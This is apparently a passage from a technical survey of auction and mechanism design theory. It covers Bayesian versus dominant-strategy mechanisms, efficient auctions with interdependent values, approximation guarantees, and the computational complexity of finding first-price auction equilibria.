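D(t, x) = [u(t, x) − u(t, x₀)] − [u(t₀, x) − u(t₀, x₀)].

This is how much more type t gains than the baseline type from switching from x₀ to x. The incentive rank is the rank of the table of these numbers, which does not depend on the baselines. It is at most 1 if all rows of the table are multiples of a single row, or equivalently if utility has the form

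u(t, x) = f(x)·M(t) + g(x) + m(t),

where f and g depend only on the prize, and M and m only on the type. Types then differ in their preferences over prizes only through the number M(t). A bidder for one good fits this form, with her value as M and her chance of winning as f.

Whitmeyer's theorem states that the incentive rank is at most 1 if and only if every Bayesian mechanism has an equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism, for any number of people, any set of alternatives and any independent type distributions. Equivalent mechanisms give each type the same expected utility and produce the same expected total value before payments.

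The table D always has a row and a column of zeros, for the baseline type and prize, so its rank can exceed 1 only if there are at least three types and three prizes. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, if A and good 1 are the baselines, the row for B is (0, 1, 5) and the row for C is (0, −4, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. With at least three types and three prizes, almost every utility function gives D a rank above 1.

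Whitmeyer's counterexample shows what goes wrong. Two agents each have type 0, 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability, and the mechanism chooses between alternatives a, b and c. Agent 1's values are:

| Agent 1's type | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Agent 2's value for each alternative is the negative of the entry for his own type. A Bayesian mechanism can always choose the alternative with the highest total value and still leave type 1 of agent 1 an average payoff of 1/3 and every other type an average payoff of 0. The total value then averages 2/3.

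Type 1 of agent 1 could be tempted to lie in two ways. Reporting type 2 leads to c if agent 2's type is 0, and reporting type 0 leads to b if agent 2's type is 2. In each case, the outcome is worth 1 more to her than to the type she reports. When she doesn't know agent 2's type, she must choose one lie, and either gains her only 1/3 on average, so a payoff of 1/3 is enough to make her report truthfully.

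Under dominant strategies, the payments must deter the better lie in each case, so choosing the same alternatives would require giving her an average payoff of at least 2/3. To keep her payoff at 1/3, the mechanism must sometimes choose a worse alternative. Whitmeyer proves that the total value can then average at most 5/9.

Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility can coincide even when the incentive rank is above 1. With a single buyer they always do, because there are no other reports to be uncertain about. But Liu and colleagues note that with several buyers and several goods, a seller who insists on dominant strategies may earn strictly less. For two goods and many buyers with independent, identically distributed values, the best dominant-strategy revenue is also #P-hard to compute, while the best Bayesian revenue can be computed in polynomial time.

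## Efficient auctions when values depend on others' information

An auction is efficient if the object always goes to the bidder who values it most. With private values, a second-price auction is efficient even when the bidders are asymmetric. With interdependent values, a bidder's higher signal may raise her rivals' values as well as her own. Whether an efficient auction exists depends mainly on whether the signal raises her own value more than theirs.

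### Why the leader must stay in the lead

Suppose two bidders have signals between 0 and 1 and values

v₁ = s₁ + a·s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + a·s₁,

where a is the weight that each bidder's value puts on the other's signal. Subtracting gives v₁ − v₂ = (1 − a)(s₁ − s₂). If a is below 1, the bidder with the higher signal values the object more. If a is above 1, the bidder with the lower signal does.

Suppose the other bidders report truthfully and a bidder's value rises with her own signal. Then, as in the monotonicity theorem for private values, payments can make truthful reporting optimal for her if and only if her chance of winning never falls as her signal rises. The rule that the bidder with the highest value wins meets this condition exactly when a bidder who has the highest value always keeps it as her own signal rises.

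With a = 2 the rule fails. Suppose bidder 2's signal is 0.4. If bidder 1's signal is 0.3, their values are 1.0 for bidder 2 and 1.1 for bidder 1, so bidder 1 should win. If her signal is 0.8, their values are 2.0 for bidder 2 and 1.6 for bidder 1, so she should lose. She is willing to win at signal 0.3 only if winning costs at most 1.1 more than losing, and willing to lose at signal 0.8 only if winning costs at least 1.6 more. No payments satisfy both conditions.

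Single crossing across bidders rules out such cases. Suppose values change smoothly and bidder i has the highest value. If a rival's value overtakes hers as her signal rises, then at the tie her signal must raise the rival's value at least as fast as her own. This is why Dasgupta and Maskin need their strict inequality only at ties for the highest value. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization in Interdependent Value Settings*, Chawla, Fu and Karlin (2018) assume the consequence directly, namely that once a bidder's value reaches a rival's, it stays above the rival's at any higher signal of hers.

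Dasgupta and Maskin also show that the condition is necessary, using the earlier case of two oil prospectors. The first privately learns that a tract holds s units of oil. Drilling would earn her 2s − 1 and her rival, who has higher fixed costs but lower costs per unit, 3s − 2. The tract is worth more to her the more oil it holds, but she should get it only if s is between 1/2 and 1, and the rival should get it if s is above 1. The proof assumes that only the driller ever learns how much oil there was and that signals are independent. If signals were correlated, the seller could use side bets like those of Cremer and McLean.

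### The generalised Vickrey auction

When single crossing across bidders holds, a version of the second-price auction that Eric Maskin described in 1992 is efficient. Bidders report their signals, the seller computes each bidder's value, and the bidder with the highest value wins. She pays what the object would be worth to her if her signal were the lowest that would still have won.

Let a = 1/2 and let the signals be 0.8 and 0.4. The values are 1.0 and 0.8, so bidder 1 wins. She would still win with any signal above 0.4. At 0.4, both values are 0.6, so she pays 0.6.

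As in an ordinary second-price auction, her report does not affect what she pays if she wins. Her value is above the price exactly when her signal is above the lowest winning signal, so she wants to win exactly when a truthful report makes her win. Charging her the rival's actual value, 0.8, would give her a reason to underreport, because that value depends partly on her own signal. By reporting 0.5, she would cut the rival's computed value to 0.65 and still win.

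Truthful reporting is optimal only if the other bidders are truthful too. If bidder 2 reported 0.7 instead of 0.4, bidder 1 would pay 1.05 for an object worth 1.0 to her. Like the ordinary second-price auction, this auction also has equilibria in which one bidder always reports 1 and the other always reports 0. Chung and Ely (2019) note that auctions of this kind usually have a vast number of ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

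The seller must know every bidder's value function to run this auction. Dasgupta and Maskin remove that requirement by letting bidders make their bids depend on each other's values. In the example, bidder 1 knows that v₂ = s₂ + 0.4. If bidder 2's value is x, his signal must be x − 0.4, so bidder 1 bids 0.6 + x/2. Similarly, bidder 2 bids 0.3 + x/2 if bidder 1's value is x. The only values consistent with both bids are 1.0 for bidder 1 and 0.8 for bidder 2. Bidder 1 wins and pays the fixed bid at which he would tie with bidder 2, which solves x = 0.3 + x/2 and is again 0.6.

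The bidders still need to know how their values are related. But a bidder who knows nothing about her rival's value can submit a fixed bid and do about as well as in an ordinary second-price auction. With three or more bidders, several sets of values may be consistent with the schedules, so Dasgupta and Maskin add a second stage in which the bidders choose among them.

An efficient auction may reduce the seller's revenue. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which the object is worth s₁ to bidder 1 and slightly less than s₁ to bidder 2. An efficient auction always sells to bidder 1, who keeps much of the value because only she knows s₁. If the seller always sells to bidder 2 at a price just below bidder 1's report, the seller gets almost the whole value, and bidder 1 has no reason to lie because she never wins. Chawla and colleagues therefore exclude some bidders at random and use their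 signals to set prices for the rest. Under single crossing and a condition on how values respond to signals, this mechanism earns at least a constant fraction of the highest possible revenue.

### When an ordinary second-price auction is enough

Maskin showed that with two bidders and single crossing, an ordinary second-price auction is efficient. Each bidder bids what the object would be worth to her if the rival's signal made their values equal. In the example with a = 1/2, that is 1.5 times her signal, so the bids are 1.2 and 0.6, and bidder 1 again pays 0.6. In *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, Motty Perry and Philip Reny used the two-bidder result to design an auction for several units of a good. It works like a collection of single-unit auctions between pairs of bidders.

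With a = 2 and independent signals, the second-price auction still has an equilibrium in which each bidder with signal x bids v(x, x) = 3x. Bids rise with signals, as single crossing in own bid and type would suggest, but the bidder who values the object less always wins.

With three bidders, the second-price auction can fail even if single crossing across bidders holds. Take the earlier example with values s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃, s₂ + ¼s₁ + ½s₃ and s₃, and let s₁ = s₂ = 1:

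| s₃ | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Value to bidder 3 | Efficient winner | Generalised Vickrey price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 0.80 | Bidder 1 | 1.63 |
| 1.2 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.20 | Bidder 2 | 1.75 |

In a second-price auction, bidders 1 and 2 cannot react to s₃, so they bid the same amounts in both rows. Whichever of them bids more is the wrong winner in one row.

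### English auctions

An English auction can solve this problem, because bidder 3's exit at a price of s₃ reveals his signal to the others. Bidder 1 is then willing to stay until 1.75 whether s₃ is 0.8 or 1.2, while bidder 2 is willing to stay until 1.63 if s₃ is 0.8 and until 1.87 if it is 1.2. The bidder with the highest value wins and pays the same price as in the generalised Vickrey auction, and the seller only needs to know who is still bidding.

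The equilibrium works as follows. At each price, find the signals at which the object would be worth exactly that price to every remaining bidder. A bidder leaves when the signal calculated for her reaches her actual signal. For this to work, the calculated signals must not fall as the price rises, and with three or more bidders single crossing does not guarantee that. Birulin and Izmalkov (2009), in *On Efficiency of the English Auction*, discuss a counterexample by Perry and Reny with the values

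v₁ = s₁ + s₂s₃, v₂ = ½s₁ + s₂ and v₃ = s₃.

At a price of 0.75, the calculated signals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75. At 0.76, they are about 0.294, 0.613 and 0.76, so bidder 1 would have to leave earlier with a signal of 0.3 than with a lower signal of 0.294. Perry and Reny proved that no equilibrium of this auction is efficient.

Single crossing holds at these signals because each signal affects its owner's value more than any other bidder's. But if s₂ and s₃ both rise by the same small amount, v₂ and v₃ rise by that amount and v₁ by 1.35 times as much. Birulin and Izmalkov's generalised single-crossing condition rules this out. It requires that when the signals of any subset of the bidders tied for the highest value rise slightly, at least one bidder in that subset still has the highest value. The English auction has an efficient equilibrium if this condition holds and, apart from three special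 cases, has none if it fails.

Vijay Krishna's *Asymmetric English auctions* (2003) had given two sufficient conditions. One of them, average crossing, applies when bidders tie for the highest value. If one tied bidder's signal rises, each other tied bidder's value must rise by less than the average increase among all the tied bidders. In the counterexample, raising s₂ by one small unit raises the three values by 0.75, 1 and 0. The average is 0.58, so bidder 1's increase of 0.75 violates the condition.

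Birulin and Izmalkov also report two findings that favor the English auction. Sergei Izmalkov showed in 2003 that it is efficient under weaker conditions if bidders may re-enter after dropping out, although re-entry also lets them signal to each other and collude. In a laboratory experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Benny Moldovanu, the English auction was significantly more efficient than a second-price auction, even though not all participants followed the equilibrium.

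### Signals with several parts

Efficient auctions generally don't exist when a bidder's information has several dimensions. Suppose an art expert and a collector bid for a painting. The expert knows how much she likes it, p₁, and its resale value, c. The collector knows only how much he likes it, p₂. The painting is worth p₁ + c to the expert and p₂ + c to the collector, where p₁, p₂ and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An efficient auction would give the painting to whoever likes it more.

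An expert with p₁ = 0.6 and c = 0.1 values the painting at 0.7 and should win 60% of the time. One with p₁ = 0.1 and c = 0.7 values it at 0.8 and should win only 10% of the time. The second expert is willing to pay more for any increase in her chance of winning, so no payments can make both report truthfully. An expert's incentives depend only on the total p₁ + c, but the efficient allocation depends on how that total divides into its two parts.

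The best the seller can do is treat the total as the expert's signal. On average, p₁ is half the total, so the painting should go to the expert if half her total is above p₂. The winner's value then averages 1.146, compared with 1.167 under full efficiency. Dasgupta and Maskin show that in a broad class of cases the generalised Vickrey auction is likewise the most efficient incentive-compatible auction.

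Maskin proved a version of the impossibility result in 1992, and Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved a more general one in 2001. In 2006, Jehiel, Moldovanu, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and William Zame showed that when signals have several dimensions, for almost all value functions, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible ignore the signals and always choose the same outcome. Their theorem allows losers to care who wins. Sushil Bikhchandani showed in the same year that if losers do not care who wins, rules that respond to signals are possible, as in the painting example.

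### Settling for part of the value

If full efficiency is impossible, a seller may still be able to guarantee a share of the highest value. A rule is a c-approximation if the winner's value, averaged over any random choices in the rule, is always at least 1/c of the highest value. With n bidders, giving the object to one chosen uniformly at random is an n-approximation.

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) prove in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* that in general no truthful rule does better than that. In a slight variant of their example, each signal is 0 or 1, and 1 is rare. The object is worth 1 to a bidder if everyone else's signal is 1 and nothing otherwise, plus a negligible amount that rises with her own signal. When anyone values the object, almost always exactly one bidder has the signal 0, and only she values it. Under a truthful rule, her chance of winning in that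 case can't be higher than her chance when all signals are 1, and the bidders' chances when all signals are 1 add up to at most 1. Each of the n bidders is equally likely to be the one with the signal 0, so the object goes to the right bidder at most about 1/n of the time.

Eden and colleagues then relax single crossing instead of dropping it. Under c-single-crossing, a bidder's signal may move another bidder's value up to c times as much as her own. The oil prospectors satisfy this with c = 1.5, and the example with a = 2 satisfies it with c = 2. The table shows how large an approximation factor is sufficient:

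| Setting | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders | c | c or 2, whichever is lower |
| Two possible signals per bidder | c | c or n, whichever is lower |
| n bidders, signals matter less when others are high | (n − 1)c | 2c or n, whichever is lower |
| n bidders, no further assumption | (n − 1)c | 2c^(3/2)·√n or n, whichever is lower |

The rule for two bidders starts from the lowest signals and gives the object to the bidder with the higher value, who also gets it at all higher signals of her own. The rule then raises the other bidder's signal by one step and repeats. When the winner first gets the object, her value is at least as high as her rival's. As her signal rises, her rival's value rises by at most c times as much as hers, so it never exceeds c times hers.

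In the example with a = 2, no deterministic rule can guarantee more than half of the highest value if the signals are 0 or 1. When only bidder 1's signal is 1, the values are 1 and 2, so guaranteeing more than half requires giving the object to bidder 2. When only bidder 2's signal is 1, it requires giving the object to bidder 1. By monotonicity, both would then have to win when both signals are 1, which is impossible. A coin toss always gets at least 75% of the highest value on average. Eden and colleagues show, though, that with many bidders even randomised rules cannot beat a factor of c in general.

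### Signals with diminishing effects

The assumption in the third row of the table, later called submodularity over signals, is that a rise in one signal adds no more to a value when the other signals are high than when they are low. Sums of signals satisfy this condition, but products, such as the one in Eden and colleagues' impossibility example, do not.

Eden and co-authors proved in 2019 that submodularity alone, without any form of single crossing, allows a 4-approximation. Their rule divides the bidders into two groups at random, and members of the first group cannot win. For each member of the second group, the seller computes a value from that bidder's own signal and the first group's signals, setting all other signals to 0. The bidder with the highest computed value wins. When a bidder in the second group raises her signal, only her own computed value rises, so the rule is monotone.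 The bidder with the highest true value is in the second group half the time, and when she is, submodularity ensures that her computed value averages at least half her true value.

No rule can guarantee more than half of the highest value. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Goldner and Zheng, 2021) describes a case in which only Carl has information. His signal s is 0 or 1, and the object is worth 1 + s to him and 1,000s to Daphne. Carl's chance of winning cannot be lower when s = 1 than when s = 0. If he wins with probability x when s = 0, the rule gets a share x of the highest value when s = 0 and at most about 1 − x when s = 1, so one of these shares is at most about 1/2.

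Lu, Sun and Zhou (2022), in *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations*, reduced the factor of 4 to 3.315 by adding a second rule, which gives bidder i a chance of winning of

½ · (1 − m₋ᵢ/m).

Here m is the highest value at the reported signals, and m₋ᵢ is the highest value among the other bidders if i's signal were 0. With a = 2 and signals of 0.8 and 0.4, m is 2.0. Bidder 1's chance of winning is ½(1 − 0.4/2) = 0.4, bidder 2's is ½(1 − 0.8/2) = 0.3, and the seller keeps the object the rest of the time. The chances never add up to more than 1. The top bidder's chance is at most 1/2. By submodularity, the amounts her value would fall if each of the other signals alone were 0 add up to at most her whole value, so the others' chances also total at most 1/2.

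The new rule works well when one value is far above the rest, and random division works well when the two highest values are close. Lu and colleagues use the new rule about 21% of the time. Otherwise they use random division, placing each bidder in the first group with probability 0.54. The mixture always gets at least 30.2% of the highest value, so the best possible factor for submodular values lies between 2 and 3.315.

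All these rules assume that the seller knows the value functions. If they are private too, a bidder can report a lower signal, which reduces her rivals' computed values, and offset the effect on her own by reporting a more generous value function. Eden, Goldner and Zheng prove that single crossing then no longer helps, and that no rule beats a random choice in general. With submodularity, they find a rule whose approximation factor grows only as the square of log n.

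Symmetry can also make approximately efficient auctions possible when neither single crossing nor submodularity holds. *Prior-Free Clock Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values* (Gkatzelis, Patel and colleagues, 2021) considers signals that are high or low and values that depend only on how many are high. The seller rejects a random bidder and learns her signal, which rules out one possible number of high signals. If a remaining bidder could have had the highest value only at that number, the seller can safely reject her and learn her signal too. At any time, at most two rejected bidders could still have the highest value, and the auction achieves a 5-approximation for any number of bidders. If the bidders belong to ℓ groups with different kinds of expertise, the factor is 5ℓ.

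### Finding the best truthful rule

Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, study how hard it is to find the best truthful rule for particular value functions, rather than a guarantee for a whole class of them. In their opening example, Alice and Bob want the same country house. It is worth 100 to Alice if it is in good condition and 1 if not. Bob plans to rebuild it and values it at 10 either way, but only he knows its condition. In a second-price auction based on reported signals, Bob could claim the house is in bad condition and win it for 1.

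In the example as stated, the seller could charge Bob 10 whenever he wins, and he would have no reason to lie. This fails if the house is worth even slightly more to Bob in good condition, say 11. He should then win when the house is bad, which he accepts only if the price is at most 10, and lose when it is good, which he accepts only if the price is at least 11, so no price does both. A coin toss guarantees 55% of the highest value, and no truthful rule can guarantee noticeably more.

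Coin tosses are less useful for assigning a task to the bidder with the lowest cost, because an occasional bad choice can multiply the cost without limit, whereas it can waste only part of an object's value. Suppose that renovating a house would cost Alice 1 if it is in good condition and 100 if not, while Bob would rebuild it for 10. If the house is in good condition, tossing a coin between them costs 5.5 on average instead of 1. If Alice's possible costs were 1 and 10,000 and Bob's cost were 100, it would cost 50.5 on average instead of 1.

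Loiseau and colleagues give a condition for truthfulness that compares a bidder's values rather than her signals. If, with the others' signals fixed, her value is strictly higher with one signal than with another, her chance of winning must be at least as high with the first. The proof adds the two truth-telling inequalities, as with private values. They do not assume that values rise with signals, so a signal might have no natural order, like the style of a building, or it might raise one bidder's value and lower another's.

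With two bidders, this leads to an exact formula. If bidder 1 wins at some pair of signals, she must also win wherever her own value is higher and bidder 2's signal is the same. She must also win wherever bidder 2's value is lower and bidder 1's signal is the same, since otherwise bidder 2 would win there and lose where his value is higher. These requirements form chains. Suppose a chain leads from a pair where bidder 2's value is only a share r₂ of the highest to a pair where bidder 1's is only a share r₁. If bidder 1 wins with probability x at the start, she must win with at least that probability at the end, so no rule guarantees more than the smaller of x + (1 − x)r₂ and (1 − x) + x·r₁. Choosing x to make the two equal gives

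(1 − r₁r₂)/(2 − r₁ − r₂).

The lowest such number over all chains is the largest share any truthful rule can guarantee. With a = 2 and signals of 0 or 1, a chain runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). Both shares are 1/2, so the formula gives 3/4, which a coin toss achieves. In the house example, the shares are 0.11 and 0.1, and the formula gives 0.5525.

An algorithm based on these chains finds the best randomised or deterministic rule for two bidders in little more time than it takes to read the values. For more bidders, Loiseau and colleagues show that the best randomised rule can be found by solving a linear program in time polynomial in the size of the input. But the input lists every bidder's value at every combination of signals, and n bidders with k possible signals each have kⁿ combinations.

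Deterministic rules are harder, and with four bidders it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some deterministic truthful rule is fully efficient from cases where every such rule sometimes falls short by more than a given factor, however large. The difficulty in the proof comes from ties, because when several bidders share the highest value, the seller must pick one, and monotonicity then restricts whom she can pick at other combinations of signals. Loiseau and colleagues build chains of these choices that encode a logic problem already known to be NP-hard. If each bidder has only two possible signals, deterministic rules are easy for any number of bidders, because the problem reduces to pairing up combinations of signals.

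Loiseau and colleagues prove that in general, with n bidders and k possible signals each, finding the winner at only the reported signals may require looking up a number of values proportional to kⁿ. This is because one very low value at a distant combination of signals can determine who must win at the reported one. With ten bidders and ten signals each, there are ten billion combinations. Under single crossing, the seller needs only the n values at the reported signals to find the winner, and a search over the winner's lower signals to find the price.

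## Computing equilibria with and without the structure

Even for identical bidders with independent values, the first-price bid formula assumes that they can bid any amount. When bids come in steps, such as whole cents, Athey's theorem guarantees that a monotone equilibrium exists but does not show how to find it. How hard it is to find one depends on how much structure the auction has.

### The computational problem

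In the standard model, values lie between 0 and 1, and bidders choose from a finite list of bids that starts at 0. Bidders tied for the highest bid are equally likely to win. As before, a list of jump points describes a monotone bidding rule.

These jump points can be irrational. If three bidders have uniform values and may bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2, the value s at which they switch to 1/2 solves s² + s = 1, so s = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Computer scientists therefore look for an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than ε by changing its bid.

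An algorithm for this problem is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input and the number of digits of accuracy. A polynomial-time approximation scheme only has to run in polynomial time for each fixed ε, so its running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. For example, a running time of n^(1/ε) qualifies, but with ten bidders it means 10^10 steps for ε = 0.1 and 10^100 for ε = 0.01.

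NP-hardness results concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether an auction has an equilibrium in which no bidder randomises. When a solution always exists and the task is to find one, the usual evidence of difficulty is a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

### Identical bidders with independent values

The algorithm of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues starts from a guess about the payoff of the highest type. Suppose two bidders have uniform values and may bid 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Types below s₁ bid 0, types between s₁ and s₂ bid 0.2, and higher types bid 0.4. Against this rule, a bid of 0.4 beats every type below s₂ and ties with the rest, so it wins with probability (s₂ + 1)/2. In general, with n bidders and distribution F, a bid that types between x and y make wins with probability

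Δ(x, y) = (1/n) · Σ F(x)^(n−1−i) · F(y)^i, summing over i from 0 to n − 1.

Let U be the guess for the payoff of a bidder with value 1. The algorithm works downwards:

1. Type 1 earns 0.6 · (s₂ + 1)/2 by bidding 0.4. Setting this equal to U gives s₂.
2. Type s₂ is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.2. Her payoff from 0.4 is now known, and her payoff from 0.2, which is (s₂ − 0.2)(s₁ + s₂)/2, must equal it. This gives s₁.
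3. Type s₁ is indifferent between 0.2 and 0. The same calculation gives s₀, the lowest value at which anyone bids 0.

Since types start at 0, the guess is right only if s₀ = 0.

| Guess U | s₂ | s₁ | s₀ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.633 | 0.246 | none fits | Too low |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0 | Equilibrium |
| 0.52 | 0.733 | 0.350 | 0.114 | Too high |

With U = 0.52, types below 0.114 have no bid. With U = 0.49, type 0.246 earns 0.020 by bidding 0.2, but she would earn at least 0.030 by bidding 0, so she cannot be indifferent. When this happens, the algorithm sets s₀ to 0. The exact equilibrium jump points are 2/7 and 2/3.

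With uniform values we could have predicted that U = 1/2. By the envelope argument, the highest type's payoff is the integral of the chance of winning over all lower values. For uniform values, this is the average chance of winning, which is 1/n for n identical bidders. For other distributions, the algorithm has to search for U. It can do this by repeatedly halving the range of guesses, because s₀ changes continuously with U, from 0 at U = 0 to 1 at U = 1. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues say that proving continuity was the hardest part of their analysis.

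Some bids may go unused. If the possible bids are 0, 1/4 and 1/2, a bidder with value 1 earns 1/2 by bidding 1/2 and winning for certain, but she can earn as much by bidding 1/4. The algorithm therefore skips the bid of 1/2. Types below 1/3 bid 0, and all others bid 1/4.

Symmetry leaves only one unknown at each step, since a bid's chance of winning depends on a single list of jump points. Under single crossing, only the jump points need to be checked, so small errors there cannot lead to a large gain elsewhere. If each payoff is off by at most γ and there are m possible bids, no type can gain more than 2γm by changing its bid.

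The numbers of arithmetic operations and evaluations of F are polynomial in n, m, log(1/ε), log L and log(1/α), where L is the steepest slope of F and α is the smallest gap between bids. In the example, the proof requires about 270 guesses for ε = 0.01 and about 470 for ε = 0.0001. The only earlier constructive result was Michael Chwe's from 1989, for uniform values and equally spaced bids.

### Why continuous bids need more information

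When bidders can name any amount, the earlier formula for the equilibrium bid is equivalent to

b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(t)^(n−1) dt / F(v)^(n−1),

but computing it can take more information about F. Suppose the algorithm can only look up F at values of its choice. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues approximate the integral with about 1/ε lookups and prove that no method can do much better. Any method needs at least about 1/(45ε), or roughly 22,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

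To see why, suppose there are two bidders and all the lookups match a uniform distribution. After k lookups, some interval of length 1/(3(k + 1)) between 2/3 and 1 contains none of the values looked up. On this interval, F might rise steadily, or it might stay almost flat and then rise sharply at the end. If F rises steadily, bids must rise too, because otherwise a bidder at the bottom of the interval would gain by imitating one at the top. If F is almost flat until the end, bids must hardly rise, because otherwise a bidder near the top would gain by imitating one at the bottom, who wins almost as often. One bidding rule can be an ε-approximate equilibrium in both cases only if the length of the interval is at most a fixed multiple of ε.

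With a fixed list of bids, the equilibrium depends on F only at the jump points, and binary search finds these quickly. The lower bound also no longer applies if F is given as an explicit formula. When F is piecewise polynomial, the continuous-bid equilibrium is a ratio of two polynomials on each piece, and an algorithm can compute it exactly in polynomial time.

### Removing the structure

The table gives the main results for discrete bids and equal chances in a tie:

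| Bidders' values | Finding an approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Independent, same distribution | Efficient at any accuracy |
| Affiliated and symmetric | Approximation scheme |
| Affiliated, fixed number of bidders | Approximation scheme |
| Independent, different distributions | Approximation scheme, but high accuracy is an open problem |
| Correlated in any way | PPAD-complete, even for some fixed ε |

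In their 2025 paper on correlated values, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give two methods for computing equilibria with affiliated values. One removes most of the possible bids, with only a small loss of accuracy, and writes the equilibrium conditions as polynomial inequalities. The time needed to solve these is exponential in the number of unknowns, which stays small if there are few bidders or if symmetric bidders share a bidding rule. The method is mainly of theoretical interest because it requires a very technical algorithm for solving polynomial inequalities.

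The other method treats bids as continuous, computes them from Milgrom and Weber's formula for symmetric bidders, then rounds each one down to a nearby permitted bid. If neighbouring permitted bids are at most δ apart, the resulting rule is approximately a 2γδ-equilibrium. For independent values, γ is the number of bidders times the highest density, so two bidders with uniform values and bids in steps of 0.01 can gain at most about 0.04 by deviating. For affiliated values, γ is 2(n − 1) times the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest densities. In Krishna and Morgan's example with joint density (4/5)(1 + xy), this ratio is 2, so the bound rises to 0.16. The method works best when there are many more permitted bids than bidders. Nobody has yet extended the efficient algorithm for independent values to symmetric affiliated ones.

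### Unequal bidders

The guessing method fails when bidders are independent but unequal, because the highest type's payoff differs between bidders. In the earlier auction with bids of 0 and 0.5, suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, their highest types earn about 0.357 and 1.286. A guess about the first bidder's payoff determines the second bidder's jump point, and vice versa, so both guesses must be right at once. A wrong guess about a single payoff is either too high or too low, which shows how to correct it, but there is no such simple rule for correcting two or more guesses together.

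Xi Chen and Binghui Peng studied this case in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023). They proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the auctioneer can use special rules for ties between two or three bidders. They also gave an approximation scheme for auctions in which tied bidders are equally likely to win. Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, any hardness result for those auctions would therefore have to concern high accuracy.

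Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved an earlier hardness result that relies on subjective beliefs. For example, Ann might be sure that Bob's value is 0 while Carol thinks it is usually high, and neither would revise her belief on learning that they disagree. With such beliefs, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Finding an exact one is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about exact fixed points, whose coordinates may be irrational.

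Wang, Shen and Zuo (2020), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, solved a special case with unequal bidders, discrete values, continuous bids and a tie-breaking rule from Maskin and Riley. Their algorithm avoids differential equations, and in their experiments it was faster and more accurate than approximating the discrete values with continuous ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, wrote that the general question, with discrete bids and ordinary ties, was still "wide open" on October 7, 2026.

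### Why correlation makes the problem hard

When bidders' values are correlated, an auction can simulate a computer circuit. The circuit designer chooses which bidders are likely to have positive values at the same time, which determines whose behaviour each bidder must take into account.

Chen and colleagues start with a simpler game. Each bidder has one known value and submits one bid, and a random draw then determines which auction she takes part in. Suppose bids can be 0 or 1, Ann's value is 1.5, and Bob bids 1 with probability p. If Ann faces only Bob, she gains p/2 − 1/4 on average by bidding 1 instead of 0, so she bids 1 if p is greater than 1/2.

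In a different set of auctions, Ann wants to bid the opposite of what Bob usually bids. With probability 6/11, she faces Bob and Carol, and Carol always bids 1. Otherwise, she faces Dan, who always bids 0. Let p be the probability that Bob bids 1. Against Bob and Carol, bidding 1 instead of 0 raises Ann's expected payoff by 1/4 − p/12. The gain falls with p because she ties with two bidders instead of one when Bob also bids 1. Against Dan, bidding 1 lowers her payoff by 1/4. Her average gain is (1/4 − p/2)/11, so she prefers to bid 1 only if Bob does so less than half the time.

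Chen and colleagues build more precise versions of these devices, which copy a probability p, turn it into 1 − p, or add two probabilities. Any circuit made of these devices has a consistent set of probabilities, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard.

Bidders in an auction respond to each other, so when Ann responds to Bob, his response to her could distort the number he represents. Chen and colleagues therefore use two bidders for each number, one that holds the result of a calculation and another that passes it on. The auctions that copy the number from the first bidder to the second leave the first indifferent between her bids, so they don't affect her choice. These copying auctions are also much more likely than the auctions in which other bidders use the copy, so the copy stays accurate.

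Chen and colleagues turn this game into an auction with correlated values by giving positive values to the selected bidders and a value of 0 to everyone else. The selected bidders almost always bid one of two positive amounts, so a bidder who values the object at 0 and bids 0 hardly ever ties with them. Three possible bids, 0, 1/5 and 2/5, are therefore enough to make the problem PPAD-complete.

The earlier NP-hardness result for correlated values uses similar techniques. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues represent a logical formula by bidders whose bids stand for "true" and "false". They add a small group of bidders who have an equilibrium without randomisation only if the formula is true, so deciding whether the auction has such an equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether any assignment makes the formula true. To limit feedback, they arrange the bidders in layers and make the value combinations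 for later layers much less likely.

A lemma in the same paper also shows that if finding a randomised equilibrium is hard with discrete values, then finding a non-randomised one is hard with continuous values. Together with the result of Chen and colleagues, this means that equilibria of correlated auctions do not become easy to find when values are continuous.

### Learning to bid

Another approach is to simulate bidders who play the auction repeatedly and adjust their bids each time, much as bidding software does in online advertising.

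The oldest such method is fictitious play, which George Brown and Julia Robinson introduced in 1951. In each round, every type bids optimally against the average of its rivals' past behaviour. In the example with two bidders and bids of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, if everyone bids 0 in the first round, types above 0.4 bid 0.2 in the second. That threshold falls to 0.34 in the third round and 0.29 in the sixth, when types above 0.96 start to bid 0.4. The averages gradually approach the equilibrium jump points of 2/7 and 2/3.

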